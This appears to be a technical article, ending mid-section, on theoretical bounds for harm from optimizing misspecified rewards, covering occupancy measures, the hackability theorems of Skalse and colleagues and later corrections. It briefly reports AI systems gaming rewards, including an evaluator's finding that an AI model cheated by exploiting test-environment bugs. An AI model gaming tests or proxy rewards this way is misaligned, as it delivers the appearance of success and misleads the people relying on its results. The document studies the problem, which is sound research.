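# Theoretical bounds on harm from optimizing a misspecified reward

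## True rewards, proxy rewards and what counts as a loss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Its designers express what they want through a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Few tasks outside games reduce neatly to such a rule. The reward function used in training tends to match the designers' wishes in the cases they thought of and depart from them elsewhere, so an agent can raise its reward while getting worse at the task. This is usually called reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles picking up power-ups and ignored the course.

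More capable systems still exploit gaps between the score and the intended goal. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating (exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids) than any public model METR had run on the same agent software. METR also estimated the length of software task that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure robust.

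Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign, and designers could typically fix it by changing the reward. A theoretical bound, unlike a later repair, gives assurance before training that a reward with limited error can do only limited damage. Stating such a bound requires a precise model of the agent's choices and a precise definition of "damage".

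### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a loop in which the agent selects an action, the environment (everything outside the agent) responds with a new situation and a reward, and the agent selects again. Formally, the process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. For a delivery robot, a state might be its position and the parcel it carries, and an action might be a turn at a junction. The transition function gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function R gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive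 later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy may randomise. The return of a policy π, written J(π), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that it earns:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

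The expectation E averages over the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own randomisation. Work on misspecified rewards usually compares reward functions while holding the rest of the process fixed. Much of it also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. Skalse and colleagues list both assumptions among the limitations of their results.

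### Visit counts and the shape they form

The expected return is not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent in a corridor must step right twice to reach a door worth a reward of 1, any step left ends the attempt, and there is no discounting. The policy "always right" earns 1 and "always left" earns 0. Choosing between these two policies with a single coin toss at the start earns 0.5 on average. A policy that steps right with probability one half at every step reaches the door only one time in four, so it earns 0.25 on average.

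The remedy is to describe a policy by its visit counts, also known as its occupancy measure: the vector of discounted expected frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. The entry for state s and action a is

F(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

The return is then a dot product, the sum over all states and actions of the reward times the visit count: J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a). Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* that this change of variables turns a nonlinear function of the policy into a linear function of the visit counts.

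Converting a policy to visit counts loses no information that matters, because one can recover the policy from them. Wu and colleagues do this by dividing the count for each action in a state by the total count for that state. Where the total is zero, the policy never reaches the state, so its choice there makes no difference. In the corridor, averaging the visit counts of "always right" and "always left" gives one half for stepping left at the start, one half for stepping right at the start, and one half for stepping right at the midpoint. Division yields a policy that goes left or right with equal probability at the start and always goes right at the midpoint. Its return is 0.5, the average that mixing the action probabilities failed to produce.

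A vector of numbers is an achievable set of visit counts when no entry is negative and the counts balance at every state. Balance means that the discounted number of visits to a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states and actions. Because these conditions are linear, the achievable vectors form a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape, such as a triangle or cube) when there are finitely many states and actions. Any weighted average of two achievable vectors is therefore also achievable.

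*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same solid as the convex hull of the points that belong to deterministic policies, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them all. Every corner therefore belongs to some deterministic policy. The solid lies in a flat space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions for |S| states and |A| actions. The converse also holds, so every deterministic policy's vector of visit counts is a corner. Suppose that such a vector lay strictly between two other achievable vectors. Since counts are never negative, neither of those vectors could include an action that the deterministic policy avoids. The policies that produce them would then take the same actions as the deterministic policy from the same start, so both vectors would equal its own, which is a contradiction. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost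 Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this correspondence for problems that replace the discounted sum with a long-run average, provided every policy settles into a single long-run pattern of visits.

In this picture, a reward function is a direction in space, and an optimal policy is a point of the polytope that lies farthest in that direction. Finding it is a linear programming problem, and at least one corner always solves it, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. A small error in the reward turns the direction slightly, which usually leaves the best corner unchanged. At certain angles, though, two corners tie and every point on the edge between them is equally good. Just past such an angle, the optimum is at a different corner, which may be far away. Wu and colleagues warn of both effects for a designer who adjusts another party's rewards to steer its behaviour.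 The designer's payoff can depend on how the other party breaks ties, and it can drop sharply if the designer is slightly wrong about that party's rewards.

### The intended reward and the reward in use

The true reward, R0, expresses what the designers intend. The proxy reward, R1, is the one the agent optimizes. Each policy has a return of J0 under the true reward and J1 under the proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) drew this distinction in a formal model and illustrated it with a robot whose designer expects grass and dirt paths. She rewards the robot for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass. The reward has no term for lava because she didn't think of it, so a robot that maximizes the proxy drives through any lava on its route.

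Marklund and colleagues' examples of proxies include the number of software tests passed and neural networks fitted to human choices between pairs of outcomes, so a proxy need not be a hand-written formula. Their model differs slightly from the one above because it assigns rewards to outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them, but the two rewards play the same roles.

Each reward also produces a policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by their return. Different rewards can produce the same ordering. For instance, doubling every value in a reward doubles every return but leaves the ranking unchanged. The harm from a proxy depends on where its ordering differs from the true reward's, so comparing reward values directly can be misleading.

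For example, a delivery agent might choose each round between abandoning the parcel, taking the lawful route and cutting across a private yard. For delivery alone, these options earn −10, 4 and 5, since the yard is slightly quicker than the lawful route. But crossing the yard breaks a norm, and the designers intend a compliance penalty of 5 for it. A compliance penalty is a negative reward for an act that a stated test classes as a breach. Proxy A omits the norm, much as the robot's designer omitted lava. Proxy B includes it but sets the penalty at 3.

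| Option | Task reward | True reward (penalty 5) | Proxy A (no penalty) | Proxy B (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the parcel | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Take the lawful route | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cut across the yard | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The process has one state and three actions, so the polytope is two-dimensional. It is a triangle whose corners are the three deterministic policies: always abandon, always take the lawful route, and always cut across. A point inside the triangle is a policy that mixes the options at random. Over many rounds, the discounted sum multiplies all returns by the same factor, 1/(1 − γ). *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) removes this factor by multiplying returns and visit counts by 1 − γ, which simplifies the arithmetic. The visit counts in the example are then the probabilities of the three options, and the return of a deterministic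 policy is its entry in the table.

### Regret

The regret of a policy π is the true return lost by using it instead of a better policy, usually the best one. If π* is the best policy under the true reward, the regret of π is J0(π*) − J0(π). In the example, the best policy always takes the lawful route and has a true return of 4. An agent that fully optimizes Proxy A cuts across the yard, because Proxy A gives that route a return of 5 and the lawful route 4. Its true return is 0, so its regret is 4. An agent that fully optimizes Proxy B takes the lawful route, because Proxy B gives that route a return of 4 and the yard 2. Its regret is zero even though the penalty is wrong by 2.

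A regret of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing the range of possible returns. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides regret by the difference between the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can reach. Here those returns are 4 and −10, so Proxy A's regret is 4/14 of the range, or about 29 per cent.

Some authors measure loss against a less demanding standard than the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained policy with a reference policy (which they call the "base policy"), such as a model of ordinary human driving. They count a result as reward hacking only when optimizing the proxy leaves the true return below that of the reference. By this measure, if a company's robots had previously abandoned every parcel, Proxy A would count as an improvement, even with the trespassing. Marklund and colleagues use a still lower standard. They call an outcome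 catastrophic when the true reward falls below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what a policy could achieve if it were chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A guarantee against catastrophe in this sense can therefore still allow a lot of regret.

Bounds also differ in which policies they cover. A bound on optimal policies limits the difference in true return between the best policy under the proxy and the best policy under the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) prove such a bound in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A bound on all policies applies to any two policies π₁ and π₂ where π₂ has at least as high a proxy return as π₁, and limits how much true return can be lost by moving from π₁ to π₂, J0(π₁) − J0(π₂). In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues use this stronger form, which includes the comparison of optimal policies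 as a special case.

The stronger form is useful because training often stops short of the optimum, and a theorem about the optimal policy does not cover the policies an agent passes through on the way or the one where it gets stuck. The stronger form also helps when the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who ranks three states and a learned reward that gets the top one right but swaps the other two. The agent goes to the correct state and looks reliable, but if that state later becomes unreachable, it goes to the one the user likes least.

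If the lawful route were closed, proxy B would still rank cutting across the yard above abandoning the parcel, as the true reward does. It also ranks all three deterministic policies correctly. But it misranks some policies that choose among the options at random, so it forms a hackable pair with the true reward, meaning that the two rewards rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders.

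## When two rewards can never disagree harmfully

Proxy B and the true reward form a hackable pair even though they agree on the delivery agent's best option. Skalse and colleagues introduced hackability to find out when optimizing a proxy could make behaviour worse. They assumed nothing about which policies an agent passes through during training, because better training can change its behaviour abruptly. For example, one simulated running robot learned to turn cartwheels and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. A guarantee covering every pair of policies would hold despite such changes, but their main theorem rules one out in most cases of interest.

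### Hackable pairs and simplifications

The definition is relative to an environment (a Markov decision process without its reward) and to a set Π of policies. Two rewards R0 and R1 are hackable on Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J0(π) < J0(π′) and J1(π) > J1(π′).

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. They can still differ, since one reward may rank two policies equally while the other ranks one of them higher.

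Two kinds of unhackable pair are easy to find. In the first, the rewards are equivalent on Π, meaning they order its policies the same way, so they never conflict. In the second, one reward is trivial on Π, meaning all policies in Π have the same return under it, so it cannot conflict with any other reward. Neither kind is much use to a designer, because an equivalent proxy has no error that matters and a trivial one provides no basis for preferring one policy over another. Skalse and colleagues therefore looked for unhackable pairs in which the rewards are not equivalent and neither is trivial.

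A natural candidate is a proxy that blurs some of the distinctions in the true reward. R1 is a simplification of R0 on Π if it meets three conditions for all policies π and π′ in Π:

- if J0(π) < J0(π′), then J1(π) ≤ J1(π′);
- if J0(π) = J0(π′), then J1(π) = J1(π′);
- at least one pair of policies ties under R1 but not under R0.

Every simplification is unhackable with respect to the original reward. An unhackable proxy is not always a simplification, because it may break ties that a simplification must keep.

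Hackability is symmetric, because exchanging the two rewards and the names of the two policies gives the same condition. Although training optimizes only the proxy, a one-sided definition would pick out the same pairs of rewards. Under such a definition, a pair would be hackable if the true return could fall along a sequence of policies whose proxy return rises. The shortest such sequence has two policies, and a two-policy sequence with a falling true return is exactly what the symmetric definition describes.

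Unhackability is not transitive. If it were, no two rewards could conflict, because a trivial reward is unhackable with respect to every other reward. A designer therefore can't show that a proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward by checking each adjacent pair in a chain of intermediate rewards. Two simplifications of the same reward are always unhackable with respect to each other, but two rewards that share a simplification may not be.

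### Why mixing policies exposes a disagreement

Proxy B conflicts with the true reward only when the agent randomises. A policy that takes the lawful route 80 per cent of the time and otherwise abandons the parcel earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 under both rewards. Cutting across the yard earns 0 under the true reward and 2 under proxy B, so the mixed policy is better than cutting across the yard under the true reward but worse under proxy B.

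The two rewards disagree about a range of mixes around 80 per cent. A mix that takes the lawful route with probability p and otherwise abandons the parcel earns 14p − 10 under both rewards. This is more than the yard's true return of 0 when p is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent) and less than the yard's proxy return of 2 when p is below 6/7 (about 86 per cent), so between those values the two rewards rank the mix and the yard in opposite orders. Because the return of a mix is a weighted average, the sizes of the gaps between options matter as well as their order, and proxy B puts the yard too close to the lawful route.

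Skalse and colleagues turn this observation into a proof, starting with non-stationary policies, whose choices may depend on what has happened so far. Such a policy can toss a coin once at the start to select one of two other policies, then follow that policy from then on. Suppose that R0 and R1 are unhackable and non-trivial on the set of all non-stationary policies.

1. Some policy π* is best under both rewards. To find one, take the policies that are best under R0 and choose among them one with the highest J1. If any other policy had a higher J1, unhackability would require its J0 to be at least as high. It would then be best under R0 as well, which contradicts the choice. By the same reasoning, some policy π⊥ is worst under both rewards.
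2. Let π_λ be the policy that follows π* with probability λ and π⊥ otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns of π_λ rise in a straight line from the lowest possible value to the highest.
3. Any policy π therefore matches exactly one mix π_α in return under R0 and exactly one mix π_β in return under R1. These numbers give π's position between worst and best on each scale.
4. If α is less than β, consider the mix whose λ lies halfway between them. It beats π under R0 and loses to π under R1, so the rewards are hackable. If α is greater than β, the same happens with the roles exchanged.
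5. Hence α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards produce the same ordering.

In the delivery example, the yard's return is 10/14 of the way from worst to best under the true reward and 12/14 of the way under proxy B. The halfway mix takes the lawful route with probability 11/14 and earns 1 under both rewards, which is more than the yard's true return of 0 but less than its return of 2 under proxy B.

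A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, so its choices cannot depend on an earlier coin toss. This is not a problem when the set contains all stationary policies, because the convexity of the visit counts means that for each mix, some stationary policy has the same returns. A smaller set may leave out the policies needed to match the mixes, but Skalse and colleagues give a separate argument that covers many smaller sets.

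### The theorem for open sets of policies

A set of policies is open if every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of any policy in it leads to another policy in the set. For example, the policies that give every action a positive probability in every state form an open set. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues holds for any environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions (at least two):

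*On any set of stationary policies that contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial are equivalent.*

The proof requires that an open set of policies remain open when each policy is described by its visit counts. Every policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability, so it visits every state, and no other policy has the same visit counts. The visit counts also change continuously with the policy, and both descriptions have |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, then implies that the corresponding set of visit counts is open too, meaning that any point in it can move a little in every direction in which visit counts can vary without leaving the set.

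Let R0 and R1 be two unhackable, non-trivial rewards. We want to show that any two policies in the set that tie under R0 also tie under R1. Let f and f′ be the visit counts of two policies that tie under R0, and let f̂ be the visit counts of some policy inside the open set.

The two policies may lie far from the open set, so the proof first replaces them with two points inside it. One point lies a small fraction of the way from f̂ to f, and the other lies the same fraction of the way from f̂ to f′. The difference between these points is f − f′ multiplied by that fraction. Because returns are linear in visit counts, the new points have equal returns under a reward exactly when the original policies do.

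The points with the same R0 return as the first copy form a flat surface, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The points with the same R1 return as the first copy form another. If the two surfaces differed, they would cross at the first copy, and near the crossing there would be a wedge of points with a higher R0 return and a lower R1 return. Since there is room to move in every direction, some policy in the set would lie in that wedge, and the rewards would be hackable. So if the rewards are unhackable, the surfaces must coincide.

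The second copy ties with the first under R0, so it lies on the shared surface, and it ties with the first under R1 too. The original policies therefore tie under R1. The same argument with the rewards exchanged shows that every tie under R1 is also a tie under R0. Two rewards with the same ties and no strict reversals must have the same strict rankings, so they are equivalent.

The paper's abstract shortens this to the claim that, for the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This leaves out equivalent pairs, such as a reward and its double. It also leaves out trivial rewards that are not constant. For example, a reward can give the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, the discounted terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which has the same average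 for every policy.

### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

One could try to avoid the theorem by ignoring policies that training is unlikely to produce. A competent learner will probably not learn a policy that does badly on the proxy, so perhaps only policies within some ε of the highest proxy return matter. Some algorithms also behave almost deterministically, apart from a little exploration, so it might be enough to consider policies that choose one action with probability at least δ in every state.

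Skalse and colleagues show that neither restriction helps, for any ε above 0 or any δ below 1. If a deterministic policy is changed to choose a random action with some tiny probability, it is still nearly deterministic, and so are all policies sufficiently close to it. If the original policy was optimal, these policies are also nearly optimal. The set of nearly deterministic policies and the set of nearly optimal policies therefore each contain an open set, so the theorem applies.

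Proxy B is an example of this close to the optimum. Both policies below take the lawful route at least 90 per cent of the time.

| Policy | True return | Proxy B return |
|---|---|---|
| 90% lawful route, 10% yard | 3.60 | 3.80 |
| 98% lawful route, 2% abandon | 3.72 | 3.72 |

Moving from the lower row to the upper one raises the proxy return and lowers the true return by 0.12. Dividing both departures from the lawful route by ten still gives a reversal, with a loss of 0.012. Tightening the restriction further shrinks the loss but never removes the conflict. Hackability depends only on whether a reversal exists, so a loss of 0.012 counts the same as a loss of 12, whereas regret bounds account for the size of the loss.

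### Finite sets of policies

The theorem applies only to sets of policies with some volume, which excludes finite sets such as the deterministic policies of a finite Markov decision process. In the delivery example, a proxy that includes the norm with a penalty of w gives the yard a return of 5 − w. The true reward has a penalty of 5, and how the proxy relates to it depends greatly on which policies count.

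| Penalty in the proxy | On the three pure options | On all random mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Hackable | Hackable |
| Exactly 1 | Simplification: yard ties with lawful route | Hackable |
| Between 1 and 15 | Equivalent | Hackable unless exactly 5 |
| Exactly 15 | Simplification: yard ties with abandoning | Hackable |
| Above 15 | Hackable | Hackable |

Any penalty from 1 to 15 is safe if the agent must commit to one option, but only the exact value is safe if it may randomise.

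Some infinite sets also lack volume, and for these the answer varies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the same work, compares a point and a separate line segment with the outline of a triangle. In the delivery example, the point and segment correspond to an agent that can either always take the lawful route or choose at random, with any probabilities, between the yard and abandoning the parcel. A penalty of 15 then yields a simplification, since all mixes of the yard and abandoning tie below the lawful route. Adding the triangle's other two edges lets the agent mix any two options. An even mix of the lawful route and abandoning earns −3 under both rewards, while the yard earns 0 under the true reward and −10 under the proxy. The two rewards rank these options in opposite orders, so they are hackable again, and the only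 simplification on the full outline is the trivial one.

In an example of the finite case from Skalse and colleagues, a cleaning robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, so it has eight deterministic policies. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans, and the true reward is 1 for each of the attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom, at 1 each, is unhackable on these policies. If it ranks one policy above another, the higher-ranked policy earns at least 1 more from those two rooms, and the kitchen can offset at most 1, so the policy's true return is never lower. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 to 0, whereas the true returns are 1 and 2.

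However, the proxy for the attic and bedroom is not a simplification, because cleaning just the attic and cleaning just the kitchen tie under the true reward but not under the proxy. It also stops being safe if the robot can randomise. Cleaning all three rooms with probability 0.4 and none otherwise earns 0.8 under the proxy and 1.2 under the true reward. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both, so these policies rank in opposite orders under the two rewards.

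A designer may also round off the differences between rooms instead of omitting a room. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each room is a simplification, because two rooms are always worth more than one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom is then worth 2.5, less than cleaning the kitchen alone, but the proxy ranks it higher.

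Skalse and colleagues draw an intuitive rule from these cases that omissions are acceptable if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. This rule does not always hold. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 2, 3 and 1.5, and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, which is worth less than either of the other rooms. The proxy ranks the bedroom above the attic and kitchen together, by 3 to 2, but their true values are 3 and 3.5. The omitted value has to be small compared with the *differences* in value between policies that the proxy ranks differently. The paper's formal condition therefore compares all pairs of sets of rooms.

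### The existence theorem and its correction

Skalse and colleagues also claim that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that includes at least two with different visit counts, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

Their proof treats a reward as a vector and turns it gradually from R0 to −R0, which reverses every strict ranking. Returns change continuously along the way, so a strict ranking has to become a tie before it can reverse. At the first new tie, no ranking has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is unhackable with respect to R0, but the tie means it is not equivalent to R0. The path must avoid trivial rewards, since otherwise all the policies might tie at once.

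No such path exists for two policies. Suppose the delivery agent can only take the lawful route or cut across the yard, and the true reward ranks the lawful route higher. A proxy that also ranks the lawful route higher is equivalent to the true reward, one that ranks the yard higher makes the pair hackable, and one that gives both the same return is trivial. These are the only possibilities, so the theorem as stated is false.

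*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies the missing condition, which is that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. It proves that when they do, every pair of non-trivial rewards is either equivalent or hackable. Along a line, the return rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so non-trivial rewards can differ only in which direction they favor. Adding a coin toss between the lawful route and the yard to the two-option example therefore doesn't help, because its visit counts lie halfway between those of the two options.

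The original proof miscounts the dimension of the set of trivial rewards. A reward is trivial on two policies when it satisfies one linear equation, R · (F(π) − F(π′)) = 0. The solutions form a hyperplane, with one dimension fewer than the space of all rewards, and any path from R0 to −R0 must cross it. Skalse and colleagues took the set to be one dimension smaller than it is, which would have allowed a path that avoids trivial rewards. With three policies that do not lie on a line, trivial rewards must satisfy two independent equations, so such a path exists and the rest of the proof works. The 2026 paper describes the omission as minor, which is true for realistic sets of policies.

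The same example also refutes the original paper's Corollary 3, which says that a finite set of at least two policies always admits a non-trivial simplification of the true reward if no two of them tie. With two policies, the only simplification makes them tie, which is trivial. The corollary fails for larger collinear sets for the same reason, but it holds if the set contains three policies that do not lie on a line. The 2026 paper corrects only the existence theorem.

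### When a true reward can be simplified

Simplifications are harder to find than unhackable proxies because they must keep every existing tie. Skalse and colleagues give a test that counts dimensions. The version below counts independent *differences* between visit counts, which allows for the correction.

1. Put the policies into groups that tie under the true reward.
2. Within each group, subtract the visit counts of one member from those of the others. The resulting vectors are directions in which the true reward is indifferent. Let k be the number of independent directions among all the groups together.
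3. Let D be the number of independent differences between the visit counts of all the policies in the set.
4. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when k ≤ D − 2.

Keeping all the ties leaves D − k dimensions of freedom in choosing the proxy's ordering. One of these only multiplies the true reward by a constant, which creates no new ties unless the constant is zero. Changing the reward's direction to create a new tie takes at least one more dimension, so D − k must be at least 2.

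The published test counts linearly independent vectors of visit counts instead of independent differences. The entries of every vector add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a line or plane through such vectors misses the origin, and the published count is always one higher. For the three pure delivery options, D is 2. No options tie under the true reward, so k is 0 and a simplification exists, such as a penalty of 1 or 15. If the starting reward already has a penalty of 1, the yard and lawful route tie and k is 1. The corrected test then rules out a further simplification, which the published test would wrongly allow, because any new tie would include the third option and make all three equal.

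Another small environment shows how much the geometry restricts the possible policy orderings. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, each of which leads to the state with the same number. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. The four deterministic policies have 24 possible strict orderings, but Skalse and colleagues found by computer that reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

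The visit counts explain the restriction. For every reward in this environment,

¼ J(π₁₀) + ¾ J(π₀₁) = ½ J(π₀₀) + ½ J(π₁₁).

No reward can therefore rank π₁₀ and π₀₁ both above the other two policies, since the left side would then exceed the right. The four points form a quadrilateral in a plane, and the ordering depends only on the reward's direction in that plane. As the direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice, which gives 12 directions with a tie and 12 arcs between them, each with its own strict ordering. In the workshop paper, Skalse and colleagues also report 24 realizable orderings, 12 of them with ties.

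For example, suppose a reward function gives 0 for action 0 and 3 for action 1 in state 0, and 2 for action 0 and 1 for action 1 in state 1. Then π₀₀ and π₀₁ both have a return of 1, π₁₁ has a return of 3, and π₁₀ has a return of 5. This reward simplifies the strict ordering π₀₀ < π₀₁ < π₁₁ < π₁₀ by merging the lowest two policies. No reward can merge the middle two while keeping the rest in order, because the equation would then allow π₁₀ to be above the merged pair only if π₀₀ were above it too, and π₀₀ has to be at the bottom. The distinctions a designer can safely ignore therefore depend on the environment as well as on the designer's priorities.

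### Errors in a model of the environment

An agent can also go wrong with a perfect reward if it plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* holds the reward fixed and compares two transition functions, the real one and the one in the agent's model. The two are exploitable if some policy is strictly better than another under the real transitions but strictly worse under the model. This definition has the same form as that of hackability, with transitions in place of rewards.

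The open-set proof doesn't carry over directly. A policy's return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, because an error in one transition affects where the agent is at every later step. A transition function also can't be negated the way a reward can, because probabilities can't be negative.

The paper instead compares the gradients of the two returns. A return's gradient at a given policy is the direction in which a small change to the action probabilities raises that return fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the two returns rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, the two returns rank all policies in the same order. This second case is the hard part to prove. The proof relies on each return being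 a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, because a relation between such functions that holds in a small region also holds everywhere.

Any two transition functions that are non-trivial and not equivalent are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. As with rewards, restricting the set to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this. The argument works for any two returns with the required properties, so it also gives the theorem about rewards as a special case.

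Whenever a faulty model reverses the ranking of two policies, some faulty reward would reverse the same ranking in the real environment. The paper constructs this reward by subtracting the real visit counts of the policy that is actually better from those of the other. The converse is false, because a faulty reward can reverse a ranking that no faulty model could. For example, suppose one reward function rewards only action 1 and another rewards only action 2, whatever the state. They rank always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 in opposite orders, but no change to the transitions can affect the returns of these two policies.

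For finite sets of policies, the existence theorem for rewards does not extend to transition functions. The paper gives a counterexample with two states, two actions and three policies. One policy takes the rewarded action in both states, another takes it in neither, and a third takes it in only one. Whatever the transitions are, the first policy earns the maximum and the second earns nothing. The third always falls strictly between them, because the agent is equally likely to start in either state. All transition functions therefore rank the policies the same way, so no pair is unexploitable without being equivalent. This also means that a faulty transition model does no harm to the ranking in this task. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite policy sets do allow such pairs.

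It also offers a graded version of the definition. Two transition functions are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one function gives the first policy an advantage of more than ε and the other gives the second policy an advantage of more than ε. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the transition probabilities are wrong by at most δ, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states. Writing h for 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, the paper's result rules out ε-exploitation whenever

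ε ≥ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

The paper presents the same inequality as a "safe horizon", the largest h allowed for a given ε and δ. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, h is 10 and the right side is about 0.83, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, h is 100 and the right side is about 49.7, out of a maximum of 100. Raising γ therefore turns the same 0.01 error in the probabilities from a minor problem into one that could involve half the achievable return.

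No general bound in terms of h and δ alone can be tighter, because the paper constructs a pair of transition functions that reaches this one. In ordinary cases, the largest reversal may be much smaller than the bound. In two exploitable examples with γ = 0.9, found by random search, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, against bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

### Whether the definition is too strict

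Proxy B is hackable, but an agent that fully optimizes it does exactly what its designers want. A critic can reasonably object that a definition that classifies this proxy as hackable is too strict. One can always write a reward whose optimum is the desired policy, for instance by giving 0 for each action the policy might take and −1 for every other action. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition of Skalse and colleagues canonical but "particularly strict".

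Skalse and colleagues largely accept the point. They call their definition arguably too strict but defend it as a starting point for theory. They see its symmetry as the main problem, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable if some elaborate behaviour has a low proxy return and a high true return, even if training would never find that behaviour. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

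But they make an exception for *simple* behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return. An agent may learn these early, when the proxy still seems to be working, and abandon them as optimization continues. Proxy B could produce a mild case. An agent that starts with the 80 per cent mix and moves to the yard raises its proxy return from 1.2 to 2, while its true return falls from 1.2 to 0. Further training would bring it to the lawful route, so the harm lasts only if training stops at the yard. The objection is therefore strongest where there is good reason to expect full optimization.

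The paper proposes two ways to relax the definition. One is an approximate version that would ignore reversals in which the true returns differ by at most ε. Proxy B would pass this test with ε = 2 because its returns exceed the true ones by twice the probability of crossing the yard, so the true return can fall by no more than 2 when the proxy return rises. The graded definition for transition functions is similar, but it requires the difference to exceed ε in both returns being compared, whereas this version applies ε only to the true returns.

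A probabilistic version would instead measure how many policies the proxy misorders, giving more weight to those that training is likely to reach. This would deal with the dishwashing example, but it would require assumptions about how training moves through the policies, which the original definition was designed to avoid. Definitions based on the correlation between the two rewards are another way to relax the condition.

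Hackability means only that reward hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. Yet Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The second half of that claim goes beyond the theorem, which rules out a guarantee for all pairs of policies. Optimizing a particular proxy could still end well. Their practical advice, which depends less on this claim, is to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validate the policy itself before deployment.

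Another option is to keep the definition but apply it to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies it to only two, the policy that is optimal under the current proxy and a reference policy. The requirement is then much easier to meet, but meeting it guarantees much less. Even proxy A, with its regret of 4, meets it if the reference policy is to abandon every parcel, though not if the reference policy is the lawful route.

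## Rewards that leave something out

The cleaning robot in the last section could clean one room without losing time for another, so a reward that omitted the kitchen gave it no reason to neglect the kitchen. In many tasks, though, the things a designer values compete for time, money or attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when an agent's reward includes only some of what the designer values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by one of the paper's reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), had already argued informally that an optimizer often pushes the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. The paper adds exact conditions under which this does harm.

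### The model

The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the designer values. The true utility U(s) serves as the true reward, but it scores the state instead of each action. It is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is always better.

The possible states are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a constraint function that is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Once the agent reaches C(s) = 0, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i also has a lower bound bᵢ.

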